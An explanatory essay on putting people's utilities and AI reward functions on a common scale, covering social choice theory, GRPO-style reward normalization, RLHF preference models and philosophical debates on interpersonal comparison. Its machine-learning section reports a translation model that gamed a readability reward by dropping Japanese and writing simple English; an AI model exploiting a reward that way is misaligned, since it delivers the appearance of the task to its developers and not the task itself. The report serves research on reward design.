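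Peitler and Schlag prove that labels are irrelevant in this case, rather than assuming it. They add an exact copy of each option to the menu and then remove the originals. With the originals off the menu, people's opinions about them can change without affecting the group's ranking. They then swap the roles of the two originals, bring both back and remove the copies. The weakened menu independence permits every addition and removal, since an exact copy is always comparable.

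Suppose we take any menu and add a polar option for each person, one that is as good as the menu's best option for that person and as bad as its worst for everyone else. These additions are comparable to the options already there, so they don't disturb the group's ranking, and the polar options still tie with one another. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks options by a weighted sum. If we set everyone's worst option to 0, the total for each person's polar option is their weight times their range. Because the polar options tie, these totals are equal, so weights must be inversely proportional to ranges, as they are under range normalization. Finally, we remove the polar options.

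Segal reached a similar equation by assuming that all dictatorships are equally bad. Here it follows from treating people alike and from the rule that comparable options make no difference. A supporter of variance normalization would object to that rule, because it means that how a person's options are distributed between the best and the worst has no effect.

Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling over the menu for bargaining, because a fair compromise should depend on what the parties can achieve together and not on what they would never accept. They recommend scaling over the setting for public policy, where governments often decide on one measure at a time and need those decisions to be consistent. They warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case can justify almost anything, and they advise using only these two rules.

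This limits the planner's freedom less than it seems, because the theorems take the setting as given. In Peitler and Schlag's monopolist example, the setting has natural limits, since no price is below cost and nobody has to buy. Many policies have no such limits, and for those they suggest scaling over the menu as a practical convenience. A government that follows this advice when deciding whether to adopt a single reform will in effect decide by majority vote.

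## How are reward functions put on a common scale in machine learning?

Developers of AI systems also scale reward functions over menus, though usually to keep training stable rather than for fairness. They need a common scale when they train one system on several reward functions at once, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers, or when they learn a single reward function from many people's judgments.

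### Several rewards at once

Suppose a language model writes four outputs for the same prompt, and two reward functions score them.

| Output | First reward | Second reward | Raw sum | First, scaled | Second, scaled | Scaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | **0** |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −1 | 1 | **0** |

When we add the raw rewards, output 4 scores far higher than output 1, so the second reward decides between them. This may be only because the second reward was scored out of 10 and the first out of 1. If we use variance normalization over the four outputs, subtracting each reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before adding, the two outputs tie.

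Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, also divides by a standard deviation, but only after adding the rewards. The model writes a group of outputs for one question. To calculate each output's advantage, GRPO adds up its rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Here the advantages are −0.90, 1.09, −1.09 and 0.90. Every total has the same divisor, so the second reward still dominates.

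In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) measured this dominance by the correlation between each reward and the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, as they are here, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. That gives 0.10 for the first reward and 0.995 for the second. Their method scales each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

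One experiment compared GRPO with a method that scales each reward separately. The task was translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, one model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote no Japanese at all, producing simple English that scored 0.99 for readability. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained version only 36% of the time. With separate scaling, the figure was 69%.

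*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, scales each reward separately for a different reason. Suppose two outputs are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, each with its own reward, and one output fails both. GRPO gives the other output the same advantage whether it passes one test or both, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Scaling the rewards separately makes the advantage twice as large for passing both tests as for passing one.

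In experiments, a small model's accuracy at calling software tools averaged 32.8% with separate scaling and 30.2% with GRPO, and 81% of its outputs had the right format instead of 76%. Another small model was trained to answer correctly and stay within a length limit. On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, it scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after training with separate scaling, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. Separate scaling also cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

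Both methods have the same limits as any scaling over a menu. For example, they produce a tie whenever two rewards disagree about only two outputs. The relative weight of the rewards also shifts unintentionally during training, because the model's outputs change.

### Steadier training or different weights?

GDPO's second step divides the combined advantages of all the outputs in a training batch by a single standard deviation. This keeps the training updates at a steady size, and training sometimes failed without it. The step can't change the balance between rewards because they all have the same divisor, whereas giving each reward its own divisor does change the balance, whatever the developer intended.

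GRPO's divisor is the same for every reward but differs between questions, so it affects how much each question counts. If 8 of 16 answers to a question are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, for the same reason that variance normalization gave Vera so much influence over the film club. Some developers have dropped the division to reduce this bias. When Liu, Dong and colleagues tried that on the tool-calling task, accuracy fell only slightly, but the model never learned the required format.

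Equal influence can also be the wrong aim. Suppose that 8 of 16 outputs are correct and 15 have the right format. The badly formatted output is correct.

| Output | Raw sum | Scaled separately | Scaled, then discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 2 | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Correct, bad format | 1 | **−2.87** | **0.26** |
| Wrong, good format | 1 | **−0.74** | **−0.48** |

When each reward is scaled separately, the correct but badly formatted answer ranks below a wrong answer with good formatting. The model almost always gets the format right, so its one failure lies 3.87 standard deviations below the average format reward.

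*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with this pattern and proposes the discount in the last column, which multiplies each scaled reward by the share of its possible range that the model has yet to gain. If the rest of the training batch looks like this group, that share is 1/16 for format and 1/2 for correctness. Stakes normalization does the reverse, giving extra weight to a party with little left to gain. The discount improved correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons with GDPO, though each configuration had only one training run.

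*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports four failed attempts to use GDPO or its variants. One of them scaled five rewards separately, which diluted the correctness signal. This could happen because, by Ichihara and colleagues' theorem, five uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.45 with the combined advantage, so correctness counts no more than the others. The evidence is weak, since one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. Still, none of the four did better than a method that counted the other rewards only when the answer was correct.

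Liu, Dong and colleagues similarly found that cutting the weight on answer length to three quarters or a half barely changed how often a larger model exceeded the limit, because the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better. With separate scaling, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The relative weight of each objective therefore doesn't determine how much of it a system will achieve.

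Other methods adjust the weights using statistics that aren't proper measures of size. *SAW* (2026) uses the standard deviation divided by the mean to compare rewards with different scales. Multiplying the scores by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. Scores of 0 and 2 have a ratio of 1, while scores of 9 and 11 have a ratio of 0.1, even though the gap is the same.

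A formatting reward has no interests, so it can't be treated unfairly. Developers therefore have no moral reason to give rewards equal influence, and can judge a scale by the system it produces. A reward's variance also may not measure anything like strength of preference. In one of Ichihara and colleagues' simulations, three rewards reflect the same underlying value of each action, but with noise whose standard deviation is 10, 1 or 0.1. (The second also subtracts a tenth of the first.) Learning is faster there when each reward is scaled separately. It makes sense to give the noisiest reward the smallest multiplier because it is the least reliable measure of the underlying value, but shrinking a person's utilities because they vary widely needs a different justification.

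### The unit hidden in people's choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, fit a reward function to the answers and train the system to increase that reward. The method has a scale, though this is easy to miss because nobody writes down a utility.

The scale comes from the usual statistical model of pairwise choices, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that people usually choose the output with the higher reward but sometimes make the opposite choice. If one output's reward is higher by d, the chance of choosing it is

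1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will choose one option over another 50% of the time if their rewards are equal, 73% if the first option's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The model measures rewards in units of the noise in people's choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that other assumptions about the noise change the curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities, and so change the objective used to fit the reward.

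The model puts people's rewards on a smaller scale when they choose less consistently. Suppose Iona and Ravi each compare the same two answers many times, and Iona chooses the first answer 88% of the time and Ravi 73%. According to the model, the difference between the answers is worth 2 to her and 1 to him. But Ravi might care just as much as she does and choose less consistently because he is tired, hurried or working in his second language.

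*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes models that give each person a consistency parameter, β, and replace d with β × d. If everyone has the same underlying reward, differences in consistency must come from β, so we can estimate who is more reliable. If people may also want different things, Ravi's choices determine only the product of his β and his reward, because doubling his β and halving his reward doesn't change the probability of any choice.

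Giving everybody the same β is therefore a normalization. N(u) is then the difference in utility at which a person picks the better option 73% of the time. This resembles an older proposal to measure well-being in just noticeable differences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard setup as using one noise level for everyone who gives feedback. Using a single noise level simplifies the statistics, but it also determines whose preferences count for more.

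*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that comparisons leave out similar information when they all come from one person. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another writes better poems. Someone who compares their answers to the same prompt will prefer the first model's answers about medicine and the second model's poems. These choices don't show which model is better overall, because that depends on how much medicine matters compared with poetry.

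### What happens when everyone's answers go into one pool

Developers often fit a reward function to many people's combined answers without recording who gave which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, this function ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning a comparison with another option.

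Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of students and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2 units, but students prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

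With more than two options, the Borda count can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the rest prefer B, so A wins. If we add an option C, and the 60% rank the options A, B, C while the others rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. B now comes first, even though a majority still prefers A to B and nobody prefers C to B. The outputs that developers choose to compare can therefore affect the result, as the list of options did under variance normalization.

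If each person always chooses the option they prefer, the Borda count replaces their utility for an option with the share of other options they like less. This loses the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities, which any positive affine transformation would preserve. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from people's comparisons of options, even with unlimited data.

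The same happens when people judge by different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of which answer was more helpful, on comparisons of which was more harmless, and on both together. They then tested each model on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. They reduced the 25% to as low as 13% by estimating a range of possible scores for each answer and judging answers by the low end of that range.

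In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much pooling can reduce average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If people choose their best option over their worst 99% of the time, β is about 4.6. When each person makes only one comparison, some loss is then unavoidable, even with unlimited data.

A case like theirs shows why. Suppose 1% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 99% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.0043. The minority chooses A over any rival 99% of the time. The majority's preference is so weak that it chooses the rival only slightly more than half the time. A therefore wins half its comparisons, as does every other option, so the options can't be distinguished from the data. But A's average utility is 0.01, while each other option's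 is about 0.0043. With many options, a method that has to guess will almost always miss A and choose an option whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.34.

The loss comes from the shape of the curve that converts utility differences into chances of winning. The curve is nearly straight for small differences, so averaging the chances of winning is like averaging utilities. It flattens out for large differences, so someone who already chooses A 99% of the time would add little support for A by caring twice as much.

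Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, another training method, never does worse than this factor of 2.34. It looks for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats on average. The name refers to Nash's work on games, not to his bargaining solution. When training has to keep the system close to its original behaviour, as is usually the case, RLHF's loss can grow exponentially with β. With some ways of choosing which pairs people compare, the loss has no limit. But average utility can serve as the standard here only because the analysis already puts everyone on the same scale. If people differ in consistency, someone has to choose a scale before we can measure a method's loss.

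### Response times and ratings

The time people take to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so the person decides sooner.

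Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer A, by 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, by 3. With a threshold of 1, A gets about 51% of the choices, even though the average preference favours B by 0.55. The people who strongly prefer B, however, decide almost three times as fast. Echenique and colleagues prove that, with enough data, choices and response times together give the average preference, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. In simulations and on data about choices between earlier and later payments, their method did as well as one that was given the threshold.

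This depends on everyone having the same threshold, and therefore the same β. If thresholds differ, the method ends up estimating the lowest one in the population. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each recognizable group, such as people using the same interface. The model also treats everyone's evidence as equally noisy. If Ravi's noise, threshold and strength of preference all doubled, his choices and response times would not change. So response times help separate caution from strength of preference, but the estimated preferences are still in units of each person's noise.

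*PEBS* (2026) reports that people use a scale of 0 to 100 differently. Some squeeze their ratings together, some spread them out, and some start from a higher baseline. It proposes calibrating the reward model for each rater, which corrects an error if two raters mean the same thing by different numbers. But the ratings would look the same if one rater's numbers were close together because the differences mattered less to that person, and calibration would then remove information about how much is at stake.

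### Voting among theories and measuring policies

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, 2020) trains agents that divide their credence among several moral theories. At each step, every theory votes on what the agent should do. In Nash voting, the theories vote strategically until none could do better by changing only its own votes. Nash voting needs no common scale, but it can ignore how much is at stake and miss good compromises.

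Ecoffet and Lehman trace both faults to tactical votes. One remedy is to let each theory choose only a multiplier and a constant for its true scores, which keeps its votes in proportion to its preferences. They show that, under certain assumptions, this leads to variance normalization. They divide a theory's scores by a measure of spread based on its average variance over the situations the agent meets. This is broader than scaling one menu at a time, but the scale then depends on the agent's behaviour, which affects the situations it meets.

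Variance normalization respects unanimity, but options that no theory ranks first can still affect the result. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in a theory that scores pulling a lever at 5 and doing nothing at 0, and 40% in one that scores them at 0 and 1. If these are the only options, the agent pulls the lever. Now add a button that causes a disaster, which the first theory scores at −300 and the second at 0. The first theory's standard deviation rises to 143, so its gap of 5 between the lever and doing nothing is close to zero after normalization, and the agent does nothing.

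In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid utilities by measuring the space of possible policies. A policy is a rule for how a system behaves in each situation. It can be represented as a point in a geometric solid, based on how often it leads the system to take each action in each situation. A policy's score for one person is the share of the solid's volume taken up by policies that person likes less. Rescaling the person's reward function doesn't change that share.

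Suppose three people share a robot that divides its time among cleaning, cooking and gardening, and each cares about a different task. If the robot spends a share t of its time on a person's task, that person likes it better than

1 − (1 − t)²

of all possible policies. Splitting the time equally gives each person a policy better than 56% of the alternatives, for a total of 1.67. Spending all the time on one task gives scores of 1, 0 and 0. Range normalization is indifferent between these policies because the total is 1 in both cases, while adding volume shares favours the equal split.

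Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to these shares, including the Borda count and approval voting. A fairness rule using the same shares would make the lowest one as high as possible. But volume depends on how we describe the robot's actions. If we list cleaning twice, once with each of two identical mops, the solid gains a dimension. For the person who wants cleaning, the equal split is now better than only 26% of the alternatives, while for each of the other two it is better than 70%. The fairness rule would then give more time to cleaning because we listed it twice.

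## Could facts about people settle the scale?

Developers can judge a scale for reward functions by the system it produces. For people, a better test might be whether a gain of 1 on the scale is as large for one person as for another. We can't learn this from preferences over gambles, but we might from other facts about people.

### The smallest difference a person can notice

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a natural unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, which should count the same whoever feels it. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) revives the idea using preferences in place of pleasures.

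They start from an example of Luce's. Nobody can tell a cup of coffee with ten grains of sugar from a cup with eleven, or eleven from twelve, yet most people care whether their coffee is sweet. So a person's preferences have a threshold, δ. The person prefers x to y only if

u(x) − u(y) > δ.

Psychologists usually set the threshold at the difference where someone picks the larger of two quantities 75% of the time, and call it the just noticeable difference. δ doubles when we double a person's utilities, so it measures their size, as the range and the standard deviation do, but we find it by observing which differences the person fails to notice.

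Suppose Nadia and Oskar share an office. Nadia wants it at 18 degrees and Oskar wants it at 22, and each cares equally about every degree in between. Nadia notices a change of half a degree, while Oskar notices only changes of two degrees. The gap is eight noticeable steps for her and two for him, so if every step counts equally, they set the thermostat to 18. It would take five people like Oskar to outweigh her. On the zero-one scale, she and Oskar would tie.

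Argenziano and Gilboa derive this rule from an axiom they call Consistency. If a change affects only one person, the group must prefer it exactly when that person does. They assume that the group has a threshold of its own, so Nadia's smallest noticeable improvement must also be the smallest one the group notices. The same holds for Oskar. One step for either of them therefore raises the group's utility by the same amount, whatever everyone else has, and the group ends up adding steps. (The sum is exact only when people's gains and losses are whole numbers of steps.)

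The requirement that the group be no more sensitive than the person affected is the value judgment. Without it, the group could count each of Nadia's steps five times and still respect every preference that concerned her alone. Argenziano and Gilboa sum up their principle as "one person, one jnd" and think it fits common moral opinions. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between the car and the shop, which is a reason to reserve the nearest parking space. A starving person would clearly notice the loaf of bread that a dollar buys, while someone who spends $500 a day would probably not notice one more dollar.

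In these cases the person who notices more also seems to need more. But a person can notice more without needing more, as Argenziano and Gilboa's own example of two bottles of wine shows. A connoisseur perceives many steps between the exquisite bottle and the ordinary one, and a layperson perceives hardly any, so the connoisseur gets the good wine, even though they may have been getting it all their life. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the layperson could learn, so over several periods it can be worth giving beginners some good wine early to help them notice more later. This softens the result but doesn't answer the objection, because the reason for giving beginners the wine is still what they will notice, rather than what they need. And some people can't learn. If a patient in agony can distinguish fewer grades of pain than a patient with a sore knee, complete relief might cover fewer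 steps for the patient in agony.

The choice of threshold can matter too. Someone who is distracted a fifth of the time, and then picks at random between two options, never gets more than 90% of choices right. With a 95% threshold, no difference counts as noticeable for this person, so the unit doesn't exist. The method assumes that people who make more mistakes care less, just as the reward models treated Ravi's inconsistent answers as weak preferences.

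### Asking people how they are, or who they would rather be

A more direct approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Happiness surveys often use a scale from 0 to 10, and we could take one point on it as the common unit. If a new bus route raises one person's answer from 5 to 7 and another's from 6 to 7, the first person has gained twice as much by this measure.

Self-reported well-being ratings can settle the scale only if a point means the same to everyone. Someone who takes 10 to mean the best life they can imagine, and 0 the worst, has already scaled their own well-being from zero to one before answering. A person who can imagine great luxury will therefore report a lower number than a less imaginative neighbour who lives the same way.

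Even perfectly calibrated survey answers might measure the wrong thing. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that people adapt to their circumstances and compare themselves with those around them. A contented slave may report more satisfaction than a self-pitying millionaire. We could decide that the slave is worse off and correct the answers, but the correction would come from our view of what makes a life go well, not from the survey.

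Harsanyi suggested asking people to compare circumstances and preferences together. For example, would you rather live as a farmer with the farmer's tastes, or as a musician with the musician's? The answers are called extended preferences. If a judge can also compare gambles over lives, the method that gave the coffee drinker's tea a value of 0.6 puts every life on the judge's scale, which gives different people's gains a common unit.

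Suppose a village can afford either a road for its farmer or a concert hall for its musician. Here are two judges' utilities for the possible lives.

| Life | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer without the road | 0 | 0.5 |
| Farmer with the road | 0.6 | 1 |
| Musician without the hall | 0.7 | 0 |
| Musician with the hall | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Farmer's gain from the road** | **0.6** | 0.5 |
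| **Musician's gain from the hall** | 0.3 | **0.8** |

Both judges know that the farmer wants the road and the musician wants the hall, but the first judge would build the road and the second would build the hall. Adler raises the possibility of such disagreement as an objection to Harsanyi in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*. We could add up the judges' answers, but each judge's scale again has an arbitrary unit, so we would first have to normalize those scales.

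Even when all the judges agree, it is unclear what their answer shows. The philosopher Daniel Hausman observed that someone might prefer to be a noble person who suffers, without thinking that the noble person is better off. If I would rather be the farmer because I think the farmer is better off, my preference depends on an interpersonal comparison and can't be the basis for it. Hausman made these objections in a 1995 article in the journal *Mind*. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo, 2026), a forum post named after the article, presents an AI-written summary of it that Hausman has described as accurate.

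### If well-being is getting what one prefers

The article's main argument concerns the view that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be, whatever they feel about it. It has three premises:

1. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare it between people.
2. The rule's comparisons are morally unacceptable.
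3. If a conception of well-being allows no acceptable comparisons, we should reject it, because benevolence and justice both depend on comparing how well off people are.

Hausman concludes that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences.

The first premise is the surprising one because, unlike most defences of the zero-one rule, it doesn't appeal to fairness. If two people each get the outcome they like least, neither has any preferences satisfied. To rank one below the other, we would have to mean something besides preference satisfaction, such as suffering. The same goes for two people who each get their favourite outcome. The scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the available options, and it must have a top and a bottom. Hausman thinks comparison is impossible if a person's utilities have no limits.

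*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009) gives a case that supports the second premise. John and a friend each get their favourite outcome, but John is deeply depressed and the friend is happy. On the zero-one rule they are equally well off, and John's depression can't change that even if we could read both their minds. Someone who says that only preferences matter can't reply that nobody is depressed after getting what they most want, because that is a claim about how preferences relate to feelings.

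The economist Peter Hammond objected that the rule favours greedy people. Suppose one person's ideal life costs $20,000 a year and another's costs $2 million, and each person's utility rises in proportion to spending. Bringing both to 90% of their maximum utility takes $18,000 a year for the first and $1.8 million for the second. Hausman agrees that this is unfair, but blames the conception of well-being, not the rule. The rule also implies that, if bacteria have preferences, moving one bacterium from its worst state to its best is as good as doing the same for a human, which Grilo finds hard to accept.

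In a reply to Hausman, also titled *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, Weintraub (1996) attacks the first and third premises. Weintraub contends that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that the third premise, if true, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. This might happen if well-being is pleasure, for example, because we would then need to compare different people's pleasures, and there is no agreed way to do that either.

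A defender of the first premise also has to explain why the other statistical scales don't compare preference satisfaction equally well. Variance normalization, for example, uses only preferences. Sen raised this problem using the scale on which each person's utilities add up to 1. Hausman replied that such a scale doesn't track how far a person's preferences are satisfied.

The reply also counts against variance normalization. Of the four shapes of preference described earlier, the bipolar person's best and worst options are 2 standard deviations apart, while the outlier person's are 4.47 apart. If the two are equally well off with their best options, variance normalization puts the outlier person far below the bipolar person when each gets their worst, although neither then has any preference satisfied. Someone who wants to measure satisfaction has good reason to reject this. But a group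 can use variance normalization to divide influence without claiming that it measures how satisfied anyone is, and Hausman's argument doesn't apply to that use.

### Do gambles measure well-being?

Even if Hausman is right about the top and bottom of the scale, the points in between are open to dispute. The coffee drinker's utilities were 0 for water, 0.6 for tea and 1 for coffee. If we square them, water and coffee stay at 0 and 1 but tea falls to 0.36. The squares still rank the drinks correctly but no longer predict the drinker's choices between gambles.

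Sen and John Weymark asked why a measure of well-being should have to predict people's choices between gambles. Suppose a drinker won't give up a tea for a gamble between coffee and water unless the chance of coffee is at least 60%. Perhaps tea is only 36% of the way from water to coffee in how good it is for the drinker, who insists on 60% out of caution. If so, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't lead to utilitarianism, because the utilities it adds up don't measure well-being. Suppose two such drinkers can either have one coffee and one water between them or have a tea each. If water counts as 0 and coffee as 1, the coffee and water give more total well-being (1 against 0.72), but the teas give more total utility as inferred from the drinkers' choices (1.2 against 1).

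| | One coffee, one water | Two teas |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities from gambles | 1 | **1.2** |
| Sum of well-being, if it is the square | **1** | 0.72 |

A group that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions and treats the two alike chooses the teas, while a utilitarian who accepts the squares as the measure of well-being chooses the coffee and the water.

Greaves responds that the objection assumes that "well-being" already had a precise scale that utility might not match. If one cube is "twice as big" as another, it could have twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to make it precise by using gambles, much as physicists had to decide what "mass" would mean after relativity distinguished two quantities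 that the old concept had treated as one.

I think this is a good defence of using gambles to scale one person's well-being, but it makes a factual answer to our question less likely. If usage doesn't determine whether tea is at 0.6 or 0.36 for one drinker, it is very unlikely to determine how the value of coffee to one drinker compares with its value to another, a comparison Greaves sets aside.

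Greaves mentions other ways to find a scale. If happiness came in discrete steps, we could count the steps between two states. Or happiness might depend on how fast certain neurons fire, and we could use the firing rate. We would then have to assume that the same firing rate means the same amount of happiness in different brains. Sevilla is more optimistic about using the brain, and argues that a person's evaluative attitudes, such as finding one's life good, correspond to types of brain state that scientists could compare. But Sevilla leaves open whether any single attitude could represent a person's overall well-being.

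### Can two people find out by getting to know each other?

This scepticism may seem excessive, because married couples often decide whose wish matters more, and the better they know each other, the more they agree. That looks like evidence that they are discovering a fact.

Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, show that a couple could reach complete agreement without discovering any fact about how their utility scales compare. Suppose Edith wants to go to a concert, which is worth 5 on her scale, and Frank wants to go to a football match, which is worth 2 on his. Edith has to guess how Frank's units compare with hers.

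| Edith's guess | Match, in Edith's units | Concert, in Frank's units | What they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Frank's units is worth 2 of hers | 4 | 2.5 | The concert matters more |
| One of Frank's units is worth 3 of hers | 6 | 1.67 | The match matters more |

If Frank accepts the multiplier Edith guesses and divides her utilities by it, the two will agree about this evening and every other, whichever number she guessed. Asking them to compare joint benefits, such as a concert for her plus a quiet night for him, doesn't help either. If both add the two utilities, any positive multiplier still gives perfect agreement.

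Real couples revise their guesses about each other over time. Narens and Luce also built a model in which two people gradually adjust their views of each other, and the result depended on the order of their experiences. They suspect this order dependence is common but haven't proved it.

Narens and Luce propose a test with three people, in which each pair reaches agreement without the third person's influence. If Edith and Frank agree that her wish matters more than his, and Frank and Gus agree that Frank's matters more than Gus's, then Edith and Gus should agree that hers matters more than his. In the simplest case, if the first two multipliers are 2 and 3, the third must be 6. Narens and Luce predict that the multipliers usually won't be consistent in this way. Their only evidence is the familiar experience of introducing two friends who ought to get on and don't. A failed test would show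 that at least one pair's comparison was wrong, but it wouldn't show that no correct comparison exists.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the evidence determines how two people's utilities compare. List concludes that it doesn't, even if we could observe every choice, facial expression and relevant neural signal. The nineteenth-century economist Stanley Jevons had noted that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another in every respect without anyone being able to tell. The second question is whether there is a fact about how the utilities compare that we can't learn from the evidence. The third is whether comparisons can still mean something if there is no such fact.

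List answers yes to the last question, relying on the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that no amount of watching the speaker would show which. People translate anyway, because they share conventions that rule out the odd readings. In the same way, we can compare people's utilities if we assume a fixed link between utility and something observable, or decide that certain states have the same moral significance for everyone.

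Just noticeable differences, survey answers and firing rates can each be used to put people's utilities on a common scale. Once we have chosen one, how those utilities compare is a matter of fact. Scientists could discover that Nadia notices four times as many steps as Oskar, but not that each of her steps matters as much as each of his.

### When a rough comparison is enough

Sen thought that this left more room for comparison than sceptics supposed. We don't need an exact scale to judge whether the emperor Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose a million Romans lost their homes, and we are sure only that each loss was at least a thousandth as large as Nero's gain. Their combined losses were then at least a thousand times his gain.

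This is partial comparability. We have a range of relative weights that we can't rule out, and we call one option better than another if it has the higher total at every weight in the range. For example, if the facts show only that Ben's weight is between 0.5 and 1.25, he and Ann should choose Q, and they don't need to settle the exact figure.

The same range settles some comparisons that unanimity doesn't. Ann prefers the default, S, to R, and Ben prefers R to S. R has the higher total whenever Ben's weight is above 0.4, so it is better than S throughout the range. But the ranking of P and R reverses when Ben's weight passes 1, so we can't say which is better, though we don't need to as long as Q is available.

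Pivato argues that we can make at least rough comparisons of well-being between people. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any plausible conception of well-being. People also compare different minds when they decide whether to have therapy or get an education, since either will change what they want. Pivato argues that someone who can compare their own past and future selves can probably compare at least some other people too. That is plausible for people who resemble one another, though memory connects people to their past selves in a way that it doesn't connect them to anyone else.

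Many public decisions need no more precision than this. Pivato's examples include disaster relief and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. The housing dispute in Cambridge was similar.

Facts about people may not settle closer decisions. If we can establish only that Ben's weight lies between 0.8 and 1.5, we can rule out P, because Q beats it at every weight in that range. But Q is the best option at the lower end and R at the upper end, so Ann and Ben will have to choose between Q and R on some other basis.

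## Can a scale be justified without deciding whose interests count?

Impartiality alone does not determine which scale to use for Ann and Ben, because a great many scales satisfy it. It requires that neither of them get extra weight for being who they are, and that no option win because of its name. Someone can accept both requirements without any opinion about whose gain is larger.

### What impartiality settles

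Let N be any measure of the size of a utility function with these properties:

- It depends only on the person's utilities, so it makes no difference whose they are.
- It stays the same if we relabel the options.
- It ignores added constants and grows in step with the utilities, so it doubles when they double.
- It is positive for everyone who isn't indifferent among all the options.

Now rank the options by u₁/N(u₁) + u₂/N(u₂) + … + uₙ/N(uₙ).

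The ranking respects unanimity because every person's utilities have a positive multiplier. If nobody prefers y to x and somebody prefers x to y, x has the higher total. The ranking treats people alike because if two people swap preferences, their terms in the sum swap and the total stays the same. It also treats options alike. If x and y trade places in everyone's preferences, no N changes, so their totals trade places too.

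The range and the standard deviation both have the four properties, and so does any blend of the form

range^(1 − t) × standard deviation^t,

with t anywhere between 0 and 1. For Ann and Ben, Q wins if t is below about 0.69 and R wins if it is above. Impartiality doesn't tell us which t to use.

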